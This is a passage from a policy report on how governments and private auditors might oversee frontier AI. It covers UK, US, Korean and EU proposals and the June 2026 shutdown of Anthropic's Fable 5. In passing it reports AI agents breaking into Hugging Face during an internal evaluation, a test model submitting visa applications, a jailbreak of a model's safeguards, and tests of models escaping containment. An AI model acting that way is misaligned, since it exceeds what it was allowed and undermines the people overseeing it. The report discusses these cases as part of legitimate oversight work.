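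Companies must tell users in advance when a product relies on generative AI or on "high-impact" AI, a category that includes some uses in healthcare, hiring and lending. Providers of high-impact systems must also manage risks and keep people in charge of the systems. Developers of the largest models, those that reach a threshold of 10^26 training operations, must identify, assess and reduce risks throughout the model's life. Foreign companies above a certain size must appoint a representative in South Korea to deal with the ministry.

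Companies can be fined up to 30 million won, or about $20,000, for failing to tell users about AI, failing to appoint a representative or disobeying a corrective order. A developer that neglects its duty to assess a large model's risks can therefore be fined only if it disobeys a ministry order to comply. The government also promised a grace period of at least a year, which rules out fines before January 2027.

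Such a fine would be trivial for a frontier developer. The ministry's orders may matter more, because a company that wants government contracts or subsidised compute has reasons to stay on good terms with the ministry that helps distribute them. But the ministry is also supposed to encourage these companies' growth, which gives it a reason to go easy on them.

### The Commons committee's ten gaps

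The Business, Innovation, Science and Trade Committee worked quickly, publishing its report on 18 November, five weeks after its first hearing. *House of Commons Committee opens major new inquiry into AI security risks* (2026) describes that hearing, held on 13 October. Former employees of OpenAI and Anthropic said they had left over safety concerns, and the MPs immediately put this evidence to representatives of OpenAI, Anthropic, Meta and Google DeepMind.

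The report identifies ten gaps in the UK's framework. The table groups them by the kind of power that is missing and lists them alongside the principles Burnham announced on 30 November.

| What is missing | The committee's gaps | Burnham's principles |
|---|---|---|
| A decision on what is acceptable | Definitions of acceptable harms and risk thresholds (I) | None |
| Power to see and check | Statutory access to models (II); independent verification of safety claims (III); safety evidence before release (V); mandatory incident reporting (VI) | Developers tell governments and the public about risks and report incidents quickly; independent experts can check them |
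| Power to control and stop | Controls on internal use, training and containment (IV); power to restrict or halt deployment (VII); safeguards for irreversible release (VIII) | People can tell when AI is going wrong and step in; bad actors cannot get hold of it |
| Remedies and protection for individuals | Liability and redress (IX); protection for whistleblowers (X) | None |

The first gap affects most of the others, because a regulator can't sensibly halt a model as too dangerous until someone has defined how much danger is acceptable. AISI can report that a model took over a simulated network in 3 of 10 attempts, but no British law determines whether that result should delay a release.

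Gap IV goes further than the usual product safety laws, which mostly apply when a company sells something. A developer can use a powerful model internally for months before releasing it, and the agents that broke into Hugging Face in the summer of 2026 were undergoing an internal evaluation. A regulator that waited for the model's release would have acted too late to prevent the break-in.

Gap VIII concerns open-weight models, which anyone can download and run. The developer can't recall the copies, so a power to withdraw the model does little after release. Any effective safeguard has to come before then. The committee is particularly concerned about Chinese open-weight models because they are cheap, easy to adopt and likely to spread through the British economy.

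The committee stresses that AISI is not a regulator and that its work has depended on voluntary cooperation and access to talent. It wants to protect and strengthen both. The main reason to give the new powers to a separate body is that companies might tell AISI less if it could also fine them, and the UK would risk losing a valuable source of information. Taylor (2026), in *The UK's AI Security Institute*, credits AISI with keeping the UK in touch with the US and China as they develop more powerful agents.

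A separate regulator would still need AISI's findings, since it could hardly hire a second team of the same quality. But if AISI passed everything on, companies would treat the two bodies as one. A workable law would probably have to list what AISI must share, such as evidence of a severe and immediate danger, and let it keep the rest confidential. The EU avoided this problem by putting testing and enforcement in the same office, and accepted that companies might be more guarded as a result.

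The committee doesn't expect a regulator to be enough and proposes five approaches that would work together: targeted rules for known risks, a statutory duty on developers to prevent harm, a framework of digital rights, criminal penalties for misusing models, and an international convention. The duty to prevent harm is the most ambitious domestic measure. Unlike targeted rules, it would cover dangers that lawmakers hadn't foreseen. However, a developer may not know whether it has done enough until a regulator or a court decides.

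A second committee, made up of MPs and peers, wants broader regulation. The Joint Committee on Human Rights' *Human Rights and the Regulation of AI* (2026) deals with harms that are already happening, such as sexualised deepfakes of women and girls, the profiling of prisoners and the disciplining of workers based on an algorithm's output. It found that many regulators handle some of these harms but no regulator coordinates the others. It also found that powerful developers pass liability on to the organisations that use their systems, even though those organisations are often less able to prevent harm. The committee's chair, Alex Sobel, called for a single AI regulator "with the teeth to ensure enforcement" in the committee's *Wide-ranging AI Bill needed to address severe human rights risks* (2026).

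The two proposals would need different staff. Testing whether a model can escape from a sealed computer takes machine learning researchers, while finding out whether an algorithm treats Black prisoners unfairly takes lawyers, statisticians and access to prison records. One regulator could employ both groups, but the work on frontier models might well take up most of its attention and money.

### The British government's position

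The government had not formally replied to the Commons report by early December. It normally has two months, so a reply would be due in January 2027. At the Labour Party conference in September, before the report appeared, Narayan, the AI minister, said that he would not "do a bill for the sake of doing a bill". *UK wants to lead the world on frontier AI safety* (Breese, 2026) reports his reasoning that the UK lacks the energy and data centres to build superintelligence, meaning AI that could surpass human control, and that copyright law already makes it illegal to develop a frontier language model in the country.

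John Buyers, a lawyer at the firm CMS, told Breese that Narayan was overstating the law. Copyright owners may sue a developer that trains on their material without a licence, but the developer is unlikely to be committing a crime. Even if Narayan were right about copyright, the argument would be weak because it concerns only models trained in the UK, and most of the frontier models that British people use come from abroad. The same limit affected Getty Images' lawsuit against Stability AI. Getty dropped its claim about the training of an image generator after accepting that there was no evidence the training had taken place in the UK.

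By 30 November the government's tone had changed. Burnham announced his four principles and a cabinet committee on AI, which he will chair. Byrne welcomed the principles and said that they echoed the committee's report. The two overlap, but the principle that people must be able to "step in" leaves open who may do so and under what law. The Prime Minister's Office also promised to pass the Cyber Security and Resilience Bill, which will require essential services, data centres and managed IT providers to report serious attacks within 24 hours. This duty would help after an attack on a hospital, but it is not clear that it would cover a developer whose model had misbehaved in a private test.

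### A US agency that must prove its case

Martijn Rasser, of the Special Competitive Studies Project in Washington, wants Congress to create an independent agency to evaluate frontier models and, at the same time, pass a narrow law that lets the government act on the findings. With only the agency, officials would still resort to emergency powers meant for other purposes, as they did in June 2026, while the law alone would lead to restrictions based on claims that nobody has checked.

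The agency would normally review a model for 30 days before release, with third-party validation and written findings. If someone reported an acute threat in a model already in use, the agency could open a 72-hour emergency review. It could then issue a temporary order, which would need independent validation and a full written determination within 30 days. The government would bear the burden of proof throughout. An order would lapse if the agency missed its deadline, and a company could challenge it in court.

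The remedy would depend on what the agency found:

- A narrow "jailbreak", or trick for getting round a model's safeguards, could require a patch and monitoring.
- A moderate increase in the danger of misuse could mean narrower access and better logging.
- A high-risk capability behind safeguards that people can bypass would lead to temporary restrictions until the developer fixed them.
- An acute threat to national security would trigger an emergency order and a classified review.

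Under these deadlines, an emergency review opened on 12 June 2026 would have had to reach a first judgement by 15 June. A temporary order could then have stayed in force until the written determination was due around the middle of July, so the restriction could have lasted longer than the actual 18 days. Rasser claims that it would have been much narrower, perhaps an order to patch one jailbreak, and that Anthropic would have known what it had to answer.

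Who bears the burden of proof may be the most important part of the design, because often neither side will be able to prove much. As AISI's directors warned Burnham, nobody can yet show that current safety methods will work on much more capable systems. A developer required to show that such a system was safe might be unable to release it, whereas the release would probably go ahead if the government had to show that the system was dangerous. Kevin Hassett, the director of the National Economic Council, has compared a possible federal review to drug approval, where the burden falls on the manufacturer. The Commons committee also leans towards putting the burden on developers, since it wants safety evidence before release. Rasser's rule protects companies from arbitrary orders but gives the public less protection against a danger nobody yet knows how to measure.

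Rasser would build the agency around CAISI, which has carried out more than 40 evaluations and has agreements with five developers to test models before release. He agrees with critics that CAISI is too exposed to politics, since the commerce secretary can remove its leaders, and sees this as a reason to establish it in law. The agency's leaders would serve fixed, staggered terms. Congress would fund it directly, so it would not depend on industry fees, and would have to renew its mandate periodically. Staff would face limits on taking jobs at companies they had reviewed.

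Congress may be reluctant to give a regulator such powers. CSIS found that the strictest state proposals on frontier AI had failed, while milder ones that resemble industry practice had become law. California's SB 1047, which the governor vetoed in 2024, would have required developers to be able to shut a model down completely. None of the newer bills in California, Illinois, Michigan or New York contains such a requirement. President Trump's executive order of 2 June 2026 on testing before release expressly ruled out mandatory licensing, but ten days later his administration in effect shut down two models.

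### Speed, staff, cost and reach

The EU AI Act shows how slowly legislation can move. The Commission proposed it in April 2021, more than a year and a half before the launch of ChatGPT, and legislators then had to rework it to cover general-purpose models. The Commission could not fine developers of such models until more than five years after the proposal. Supporters of regulation reply that a statute can leave the details to instruments that change faster. For example, the Commission can adjust the compute threshold without a new act, and a code of practice can change as the technology does. The Commons committee likewise says that regulation will have to become more flexible.

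Speed is also a problem for individual decisions, because developers examine their own models for months and an emergency review would have only 72 hours. Rasser argues that the review could still be credible because it would only check a specific claim against results the agency already held from its pre-release review. This is reasonable for a reported jailbreak of a known model, but it would work less well for a behaviour that the first review had never tested.

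Expertise is the harder constraint, and the US is furthest behind. According to Rasser, CAISI has about 30 staff and has received about $30 million since 2024. He cites an estimate by the American think tank Institute for Progress that a properly equipped CAISI would cost about $84 million a year, which he compares to the price of one F-35 fighter. The agency he proposes could pay above normal civil service rates and borrow specialists from the National Security Agency and the national laboratories. The EU AI Office can bring in outside experts for an evaluation. These measures help, but the people best qualified to check frontier models often work, or hope to work, for the companies that build them.

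Critics also worry that regulation favours large firms, which can spread the cost of lawyers and documentation over more customers. The usual response is to exempt small firms. CSIS notes that many US bills apply only above high thresholds for computing power, cost or revenue, and the EU reserves its heaviest duties for models with systemic risk. Rasser adds that companies can plan for the cost of a scheduled review, whereas a sudden shutdown can threaten the survival of small businesses that depend on a model. One such business, the Anthropic customer Legion LegalTech, told a court that losing access was eroding its viability. Rasser also expects certification to help American companies sell abroad, as a federal security scheme for cloud services helped companies sell to the government. This doesn't fully answer the critics, because the companies that can easily afford certification will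 benefit most. A fine at the EU's €15 million ceiling could also weigh most heavily on small developers.

A regulator's power over foreign developers depends on how much they want to sell in its market. The Commons committee notes that the American and Chinese companies behind most of the leading models are outside British jurisdiction. The EU applies its Act to any developer that puts a model on the European market, wherever it is based, and Article 54 requires most foreign developers to appoint a representative in the EU. Because fines depend on worldwide turnover, a company can't reduce them by earning little in Europe. But it can decline to sell there, which is a greater risk for countries with smaller markets than for the EU.

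Restricting market access does not stop people from downloading a model from a foreign website, so the committee looks to an international convention for such cases. Rasser proposes that allied countries begin by recognising each other's security reviews, then agree on common tests and eventually align their export controls. A developer would face one review instead of several, and a country without the staff or access to test frontier models could rely on another's results. The allies he has in mind do not include China, whose developers release many of the open-weight models that worry the committee.

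## Security reviews run by the executive

Congress has not created the agency that Rasser proposes. Meanwhile, President Trump has assigned the review of frontier models to security and intelligence agencies through orders that he or a successor can change without a vote.

### The case for security agencies

Cyber attacks and biological weapons are among the gravest dangers of frontier models, and governments already employ people who work on both. To judge how much a model would help an attacker, a reviewer must first know what attackers can do without it. The National Security Agency (NSA) is well placed to know this because it spies on foreign communications and helps defend the US government's most sensitive networks. AISI's tests can show that a model can take over a simulated company. An intelligence agency may also know which hostile groups lack that ability today and which real networks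 are as weakly defended as the simulation.

Much of that evidence is classified, and a regulator that had to publish its reasons could not use it without risking the source. The tests are also sensitive. If the government published the exact tasks that worry it most, attackers would learn where to look, and a developer could train a model to score just below the threshold.

Security agencies can also act quickly, without the consultation that the EU AI Office must hold before it evaluates a model. In June 2026 the US government forced a company to withdraw two models on the evening it sent the order. If someone were using a model to attack hospitals, the hours saved could matter more than any defect in the procedure.

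Vinh Nguyen, formerly the NSA's chief AI officer, makes a more modest case in the Council on Foreign Relations' *Five Ways to Make the New AI Task Force a Success* (2026). Nguyen argues that nobody will trust the leading AI companies to define safety, choose what to measure and judge their own results. The companies would probably test for dangerous cyber, biological and chemical skills, for AI that can develop itself, and for loss of control, but security officials would also want to know whether a model can work out classified information. Nguyen would have an institution such as Sandia National Laboratories pass the officials' priorities on to the industry, and would give civil society groups a similar way to raise harms to children or privacy. The security agencies would then help decide what to test, but not necessarily what companies may release.

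### What Executive Order 14409 provides

On 2 June 2026, Trump signed the order published in the Federal Register as *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (2026). It gave several agencies 60 days, until 1 August, to develop a secret test of models' cyber capabilities and a voluntary procedure for examining the most capable models early.

Under section 3(a), the agencies must create a "classified benchmarking process" and use it to set the threshold at which a model becomes a "covered frontier model". The Director of the NSA decides whether a particular model has reached it. The order contains no figure like the computing thresholds in President Biden's order or the EU AI Act. The law firm Ropes & Gray (2026) points out that developers may therefore not know in advance whether their models qualify. The public cannot comment on the criteria, although it can usually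 comment on federal standards. The agencies may share their assessments with developers "as appropriate".

Under the voluntary framework in Section 3(b), a developer can ask the government whether a model in development is covered. It can also give the government access for up to 30 days before releasing the model to "trusted partners", though it could offer a shorter period, such as a week. The developer can help choose these partners, who get early access partly so that operators of critical infrastructure can strengthen their defences. The public launch may come later still.

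| Body | Role in reviewing models |
|---|---|
| NSA, part of the Pentagon | Helps design the test and the framework; its director designates covered models |
| Treasury | Helps design the test and the framework |
| Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA) | Helps design both; its director advises on designations |
| National Cyber Director and the President's science adviser | Advise on the design and on designations |
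| National Institute of Standards and Technology | Advises on the design; has no named role in designations |

CAISI is part of the last of these bodies, so it has only a supporting role. The order also addresses only some of the reasons for involving security agencies, because the benchmark measures only cyber capabilities. A model that could help someone make a virus but was poor at hacking would presumably fall below the threshold. CAISI can still test such a model, but only under its voluntary agreements.

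Section 3(c) of the order states that nothing in section 3 authorises a "mandatory governmental licensing, preclearance, or permitting requirement" for new models. This limit applies only to section 3. Section 5 preserves the powers agencies hold under other laws, so the Commerce Department could demand a licence under a different law without breaching the order, and it did so ten days later. Section 5 also prevents anyone from using the order to claim rights against the government in court.

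The Congressional Research Service's *Controlling Advanced Artificial Intelligence* (2026) identifies several weaknesses in the voluntary design. Major developers might decline to take part, the criteria might be too narrow, or the review might be too short to find the risks. The order also relies on existing budgets. It tells the Treasury to form a clearinghouse to coordinate finding software flaws and distributing fixes, but the Treasury had not specifically requested money for one. If federal systems hold sensitive details of many companies' models, hackers also have a new reason to attack those systems.

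The agencies that review AI models are also customers for them. Three days after the order, Trump signed a memorandum telling the security agencies to adopt AI faster. The White House's *President Donald J. Trump Signs Historic Directive on AI* (2026) describes the aim as getting the most advanced systems to "America's warfighters and intelligence professionals". An agency that wants a model for its own operations has a reason to approve it. The NSA is supposed to treat a model's ability to find software flaws as a danger, but it also spies on foreign networks, and the same ability is valuable for that work. The order allows limits on how the government uses a model during the review but doesn't set the terms.

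### The June shutdown and the GPT-5.6 request

The Pentagon had already designated Anthropic a supply-chain risk in March, a label it usually reserves for foreign adversaries, and Anthropic was challenging this in court. Meanwhile, the Commerce Department kept in place its agreement to test Anthropic's models before release. The Atlantic Council's *The Fable 5 shutdown and the troubling precedent it sets* (2026) criticises this inconsistency.

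Researchers at Amazon, which invests in Anthropic and supplies it with computing power, reportedly found a way around the safeguards on Fable 5, one of Anthropic's newest models. According to the government's account, given by former White House AI czar David Sacks, officials asked Anthropic to fix the weakness or withdraw the model, and Anthropic refused.

At 5:21 pm on Friday 12 June, Anthropic received a letter from the Commerce Department ordering it to stop all foreign nationals from using Fable 5 and its more restricted counterpart, Mythos 5. The company reportedly had as little as 90 minutes to comply. The ban applied to foreign nationals inside the US as well as abroad, including Anthropic's foreign employees.

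The government did not publish the legal basis, but Rozenshtein (2026), in *A Kill Switch for Frontier AI*, explains the likely one. US export rules treat the release of controlled technology to a foreigner in the US as an export to that person's home country. The Commerce Department can also write to a single company to say that it needs a licence, with immediate effect and no public consultation. Officials had used such letters to block sales of advanced chips to China, but had never before used export controls to restrict access to an AI model. (It is far from clear that using a model over the internet counts as an export.)

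Anthropic could not comply with the ban as written because it had no reliable way to check users' nationality in real time. An internet address may show that someone is in Chicago, but not whether that person is American or French. The company therefore withdrew both models from everyone within hours, including Americans, to whom the order did not apply. Rozenshtein adds that restrictions on foreign employees could keep away some of the researchers needed to fix the problem.

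Sacks and Anthropic disagreed about how dangerous the weakness was. Sacks said it enabled the "operability of a cyber weapon". Anthropic said the tester had found a narrow jailbreak that exposed a few minor vulnerabilities, which the government already knew about and which other public models, including OpenAI's GPT-5.5, could also find. More than 100 cybersecurity leaders made a similar argument in an open letter. The government disclosed no specific threat, so outsiders have little basis for deciding who was right.

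Anthropic's best argument is its comparison with other models, because shutting down one model gives little protection if attackers can switch to another. According to Rozenshtein, the government reportedly had no plans to put similar controls on models with comparable cyber capabilities. This is hard to explain if officials were responding only to what Fable 5 could do. It makes more sense if, as Sacks claimed, the deciding factor was Anthropic's refusal to cooperate.

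Anthropic restored Fable 5 worldwide on 1 July. In the letter lifting the controls, Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick said the company had agreed to look for security risks, report malicious activity and coordinate with the government on future models. Mythos 5 returned only for approved US organisations. The two sides negotiated these terms in private, so the terms offer little guidance to the next company.

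The government stopped a model in an evening but then took more than two weeks to agree on the conditions for bringing it back. Officials probably had to judge Fable 5 without the classified benchmark, which was not due until August.

The government has also slowed a release without issuing an order. Conner (2026) recounts in *The Many Open Questions* that OpenAI initially limited the release of GPT-5.6 at the government's request. This can be more proportionate than a shutdown, since some customers can use the model while officials examine it. But a request leaves the company without a formal decision to appeal, and the government doesn't publish its reasons. A request can also affect other countries' oversight bodies, as when AISI lost access in the autumn.

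### The Super Intelligence Force

On 29 September 2026, Trump signed an executive order to replace the term "artificial intelligence" with "super intelligence", which the White House's *President Donald J. Trump Inaugurates The Era of Super Intelligence* (2026) presents as the start of a new era. The heads of six AI companies signed a voluntary accord on safety controls at about the same time. On 4 October Trump announced the Super Intelligence Force, a task force that coordinates federal work on AI. It has four leaders, who report to Trump and his chief of staff, Susie Wiles, according to Fortune's *Trump names national intelligence director Jay Clayton* (2026):

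- Jay Clayton, the Director of National Intelligence, chairs the Force. With the National Cyber Director, Sean Cairncross, Clayton also runs a working group on the accord.
- Emil Michael, the Pentagon's chief technology officer, is building a system through which companies will give the government early warning of breaches, hacks and jailbreaks.
- Andrew Ferguson chairs the Federal Trade Commission, which protects consumers and competition.
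- Scott Kupor directs the Office of Personnel Management, which Order 14409 told to expand the hiring of cybersecurity specialists.

The Force has to promote AI as well as guard against it. ABC News' *President Donald Trump announces creation of 'Super Intelligence Force' AI task force* (2026) quotes a post in which Trump said the Force would ensure that America "continues to lead the World in Super Intelligence" and protect the interests of all Americans. Clayton described a similar balance to the Wall Street Journal, and Deccan Chronicle's *White House AI Task Force Will Prevent 'Overregulation'* (2026) reports his plan to assess the technology's risks and opportunities while preventing regulation that stifles innovation.

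At its first official meeting, on 15 October, the Force adopted a charter and began a 120-day period, ending on 12 February 2027, for deciding how the government should handle AI. It also commissioned a report from the President's outside science advisers. Gold (2026), in *White House’s AI task force gets to work*, lists the report's three subjects as cybersecurity and critical infrastructure, biosecurity and other dual-use applications, and "model control and accountability". The report could therefore cover biological weapons and loss of control, which the benchmark in Order 14409 leaves out.

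The Force's first case concerned an Anthropic test model that had submitted visa applications. The Force's leaders warned all AI companies that they would not tolerate "delayed notification, inadequate corrective action, and a failure to take responsibility". But the October meeting did not discuss new laws or rules, according to a White House account cited in *Super Intelligence Force starts work with a 120-day clock* (Stan, 2026).

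The Force rests on the President's authority over the executive branch, so it has no statutory power of its own to demand documents, stop a release or impose a fine. The effect of its warning depends on what its members can do in their other jobs, and on the Commerce Department, which has shown it will use export controls. Trump could also easily dissolve the Force.

In early December, the Force and the six companies agreed on dates for setting up internal safety teams and hiring outside auditors. These pledges remain voluntary, as Stan (2026) notes in *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to ‘monitor model safety’*.

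### Whether the framework works as a licence

Conner calls the administration's arrangements a "de facto" licensing system. The framework for early access was due on 1 August, but the government had not published it when Conner wrote in mid-October. Outsiders did not know which models it covered, who could see it or whether it stopped developers from sharing models with foreign governments. A lawsuit seeks the framework's release.

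Order 14409 does not require a company to get official approval before selling its product, as a normal licensing system would, and a developer can lawfully decline the review. But a developer might not feel free to do so. Ropes & Gray warned that voluntary frameworks tend to become the expected standard once many companies join, leaving the others open to informal pressure and damage to their reputations. The June letter added a far larger risk. A developer now has to weigh a 30-day review against the possibility of losing its main product in an evening. Although the order makes cooperation voluntary, Anthropic's agreement to coordinate on future models was part of the deal that lifted the controls.

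The order itself does not amount to a licensing scheme, but in some ways a developer is worse off than an applicant for a licence. A drug company seeking approval can find out what evidence it needs and how to challenge a refusal. An AI developer may feel the same pressure to submit its product without knowing either. The public may not know whether a new model passed the review, needed fixes first or was never reviewed.

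The administration's defence starts with the order itself, which makes participation voluntary and disclaims any licensing requirement. A senior White House official told Politico anonymously that export controls on Fable 5 were "a last resort after begging them for hours to work with us". Sacks accused Anthropic of putting a consumer product ahead of safety. Clayton's concern about overregulation suggests another defence, which is that officials can deal with one dangerous model informally without burdening every developer with new rules.

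This argument explains why the government intervened, but it doesn't justify keeping the criteria secret. A government that believes an attack is imminent should not have to write a regulation before it acts. If Sacks's account is right, officials also tried a narrower remedy first.

Secrecy also makes it harder to rule out a political motive. Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth publicly celebrated the shutdown as proof that the Pentagon had been right to break with Anthropic. His remarks don't show that hostility influenced the Commerce Department. But if the criteria were public, Anthropic could ask whether officials had applied them equally to its rivals.

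Anthropic also accepts that the government needs a power to intervene. Days before the letter arrived, its chief executive, Dario Amodei, wrote that the government should be able to block a frontier model if a third-party assessment found unacceptable risks. He also wanted protection against favouritism and arbitrary decisions. The harder disagreement is about what the government must show before it stops a model.

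The Atlantic Council proposes keeping some technical details of the tests classified while publishing the criteria for restricting a model. The criteria would specify which capabilities trigger a review, how severe a danger must be, how much notice a company gets and how it can appeal. This approach would keep most of the benefits of secrecy, because attackers would learn little from a rule that officials will review any model able to take over a well-defended network. The test questions could also stay secret so that developers could not train for them.

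The Atlantic Council would also put CAISI in charge of evaluations and let the Commerce Department restrict a model only after CAISI had made a written finding. Emergency orders would expire after 30 days unless the government produced new evidence. A written finding would have given Anthropic something specific to contest in June.

As with AISI, companies might tell CAISI less if its findings could lead to a shutdown. The June case may already have made private testers less willing to share what they find, since Amazon's researchers reportedly found a flaw and the government's response took the whole product off the market. The Atlantic Council therefore recommends that the thresholds for review not depend on what companies volunteer. CAISI would then need a way to examine models whose developers had volunteered nothing, which Order 14409 does not provide.

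## Private auditors and industry self-regulation

Order 14409 leaves the testing of frontier models to a few federal agencies, which have kept their criteria secret. Supporters of private auditing would move most of the testing out of government, and they propose two kinds of body. An independent verification organisation is a private expert body, licensed by government, that checks AI systems against set safety criteria. A self-regulatory organisation is run by the industry and writes and enforces rules for its members under a government agency's supervision.

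### The case for checking the checkers

The US already supervises company accounts in this way. Private accountants audit every listed company, and the Public Company Accounting Oversight Board inspects the accountants. This arrangement lets a small public body supervise far more audits than it could carry out itself. Congress created the board in 2002, after the accounting scandal at Enron, and the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC) approves its budget.

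AI has a similar shortage of public inspectors. CAISI has about 30 staff, by Rasser's count, and cannot match the salaries of AI companies. A private auditing firm might be able to match them, and it could also specialise. Checking an AI tutor for schools takes people who understand teaching as well as people who can break a model's safeguards. Private auditors could between them employ experts on classrooms, hospitals and power stations, which a single government laboratory is unlikely to do.

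Competition might also improve the tests. Nobody yet knows the best way to test an AI agent, so a single official method could easily be the wrong one. Several auditors could try different methods, and the licensing body could require the ones that worked. But if developers choose their auditors, an auditor can also win business by being lenient.

Some supporters also have a political reason. Gadinis (2026), in *Trump just explained why an AI agency cannot work. He is right*, prefers independent standard-setting and auditing to a regulator that the White House controls. The Federation of American Scientists' *We Need An Independent AI Evaluation Clearinghouse* (2026) argues that recent Supreme Court decisions have made federal agencies less independent and weakened the role of their expertise. It argues that neutral technical work inside agencies will become harder, so Congress should create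 a body to oversee private auditors.

Private auditing reduces the political risk but doesn't remove it. A president who can pressure an agency that tests models can probably also pressure an agency that licenses private auditors. The licensing body could be private too, like the non-profit that accredits American engineering degrees, but then voters would have even less control over it.

### How an independent verification organisation would work

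*Key Institutional Considerations for Designing Effective Independent Verification Organizations* (Kalkar, Chowdhury and colleagues, 2026) sets out a detailed design for such organizations. Its four authors all belong to a foundation for independent AI evaluation, so they have a stake in the idea. One of the paper's examples is a tutoring program that an education company has built on another developer's frontier model.

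Legislators would first decide which uses of AI need an outside check, based on factors such as how severe the harm could be and how vulnerable the people affected are. The same model might need a check when it screens job applicants but not when it drafts emails. For an AI tutor, a separate fund would choose an organisation licensed to evaluate AI in education. Before testing, the organisation would write down the question it wanted to answer, the version of the tutor it would examine and the evidence it needed.

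Some of that evidence, such as complaints from schools, would come from the company that sells the tutor. The rest, such as details of the training data, would come from the developer of the underlying model, which might not want to share it. Michigan's state auditors have already faced a similar problem. The state's unemployment agency relied on an outside supplier for data about its benefits software, and failed to give the auditors complete data on time. Under the design, an arbitrator would make binding decisions in disputes over access to evidence. If evidence was still missing, the auditor could report that it was unable to reach a conclusion, so a company could not pass by withholding evidence that would make it fail.

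The company could dispute the findings or fix the faults, and the auditor would then retest the tutor. The company and the licensing body would see the full report. The public would get a statement of what the auditor had examined, the overall result and its limits.

A pass would apply only to that version of the tutor, in the setting the auditor examined. It would not certify the developer or its other products, and a major update would need a new assessment. Kalkar and colleagues want regulators, courts and insurers to treat findings as evidence and make their own decisions. Connecticut's HB 5222 offers a more definite reward by letting a verified company use the result as "evidentiary support" if someone sues it. This gives companies a reason to volunteer, but it also makes a lenient auditor more valuable to a company that fears lawsuits.

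The licensing body would review each auditor periodically and inspect a sample of its work, some of it chosen at random. If a conclusion was unsupported, the auditor would have to pay for further testing. An auditor with serious or repeated failures would get no new assignments and could lose its licence. It could also lose its licence for mishandling a company's secrets. Ohio's HB 628, a bill introduced in December 2025, would also let the state revoke a licence if the auditor lost its independence or its methods became obsolete.

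The table draws on Kalkar and colleagues' survey of American laws and bills as of October 2026.

| Law or bill | Status | Who licenses the auditors | When a developer needs an audit |
|---|---|---|---|
| Connecticut HB 5222 | Law since May 2026 | Department of Consumer Protection (up to five auditors in a pilot) | Voluntary |
| Illinois SB 315 | Law since July 2026 | No body named | Every year from 2028, for large frontier developers |
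| California SB 813 | Law since September 2026 | Government Operations Agency | Voluntary |
| Ohio HB 628 | Bill | Attorney General | Voluntary |
| Great American AI Act | Federal discussion draft | CAISI | Twice a year, for frontier models |
| FRONTIER AI Act | Bill in Congress | Department of Commerce | Twice a year, for very large frontier developers |

California and Connecticut license auditors but don't require developers to use them, while Illinois requires audits without licensing the auditors. The FRONTIER AI Act, which has support from both parties, would require audits and license the auditors. But the Commerce Department, which would issue the licences, also promotes American technology abroad and ordered the June shutdown. An auditor that depended on the department for a licence might hesitate to contradict it about a particular model.

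Most of the measures with a defined scope cover only catastrophic risks. A draft bill that Anthropic floated in Congress would let the government act only on an imminent risk of at least 50 deaths or $1 billion in damage. Kalkar and colleagues object that this leaves out more common harms and the needs of the many organisations that use AI but don't build it. A narrow scope does help at the start, because the few people qualified to do this work can concentrate on the dangers that would be hardest to reverse.

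### Illinois SB 315

Illinois will require large frontier developers to have their catastrophic risk assessments independently audited every year from 2028. The auditor must be "competent" and "financially independent" of frontier companies. Since the law names no body to license auditors, developers will presumably choose and pay their own. If so, "financially independent" cannot mean that an auditor takes no money from the developer. It must mean something weaker, such as owning no shares in the developer and selling it no other services.

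The leading AI companies release a new model about every two months on average, so a company could release six between annual audits. An annual audit can still show whether the company assesses risks properly and follows its own procedures. It is much less useful for deciding whether a particular model is safe to release, which is what AISI's pre-release tests try to establish. The twice-yearly assessments in the FRONTIER AI Act would shorten the gap but still miss some releases.

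The audits may also never begin. The Great American AI Act would displace some state laws on AI, and Congress has more than a year to act before the first audits in Illinois are due.

### FINRA and the proposals for an AI version

The usual model for a self-regulatory organisation in AI is the Financial Industry Regulatory Authority (FINRA), a private non-profit that oversees American stockbrokers. Under the Securities Exchange Act of 1934, nearly every firm that trades securities for the public has to join, so a firm that FINRA expels generally cannot stay in the business. FINRA has more than 3,000 member firms, whose fees pay for most of its work.

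FINRA drafts rules with the industry's help and submits them to the SEC, which invites public comment and can reject them. FINRA also inspects its members and can fine, suspend or expel them. A member can appeal within FINRA, then to the SEC and finally to a federal court. The SEC inspects FINRA and can change its rules and remove its officers. The industry supplies the expertise and most of the money, but the SEC can overrule FINRA.

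Several people proposed something similar for AI in the summer of 2026. In July, Demis Hassabis, the head of Google DeepMind, called for an American-led standards body that would vet frontier models before release and could slow the industry down if necessary (Constantin, *Hassabis wants a FINRA-style referee for frontier AI*, 2026). Within a week, Claims Journal's *US Considers Creating Finra-Like Watchdog to Vet Top AI Models* (2026) reported that the Trump administration was considering an independent regulator that would vet models with the industry's input. In September, OpenAI said it was working on a standards body with Anthropic and Google (The Straits Times, *OpenAI, Anthropic and Google are working to create an AI standards body*, 2026). In October, *CFR outlines priorities for White House AI task force* (Daws, 2026) reported that Jay Clayton, chair of the Super Intelligence Force,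 might let industry leaders set up such a body.

An AI version of FINRA would lack some of the conditions that make FINRA effective. FINRA can discipline a broker with little risk to itself because it doesn't depend heavily on any one of its 3,000 member firms. A body for frontier developers might have six or ten members, each paying a large share of its budget and probably expecting a large say in its rules. Expulsion would also have little effect unless Congress required developers to be members to sell a model. Rivals that agreed to delay their products could face antitrust claims, so the power to slow the industry that Hassabis proposes would probably require a law.

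A law might run into difficulties of its own, because the US Constitution limits how much public power Congress can give a private body. In 2024 a federal appeals court held that FINRA probably could not expel a firm before the SEC had a chance to review the decision. Kevin Frazier, a legal scholar at the University of Texas, asks whether an AI version of FINRA would survive such a challenge. *Frazier on Whether a FINRA for AI Survives Constitutional Scrutiny* (Legal Theory Blog, 2026) reports his view that existing government systems are not suited to detecting the risks of advanced models or judging the companies' safeguards.

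A self-regulatory body can miss misconduct that falls outside its authority. FINRA and its predecessor supervised Bernard Madoff's brokerage for decades while he ran an enormous fraud through the firm's investment advice business, over which FINRA said it had no authority. An AI body that vetted models only before release could similarly miss what developers do with them internally. Steele (2026), in *Financial Crises Teach Us That AI Self-Regulation Must Not Replace a Broader...*, concludes from the history of finance that self-regulatory organisations can have a narrow role but cannot replace public oversight.

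### The White House Accord on Super Intelligence

The administration has so far chosen something looser than FINRA. On 29 September 2026 Google, Anthropic, Meta, OpenAI, Nvidia and Elon Musk's SpaceX, which owns xAI, signed the two-page White House Accord on Super Intelligence. Mascellino (2026), in *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord*, describes its four layers of control:

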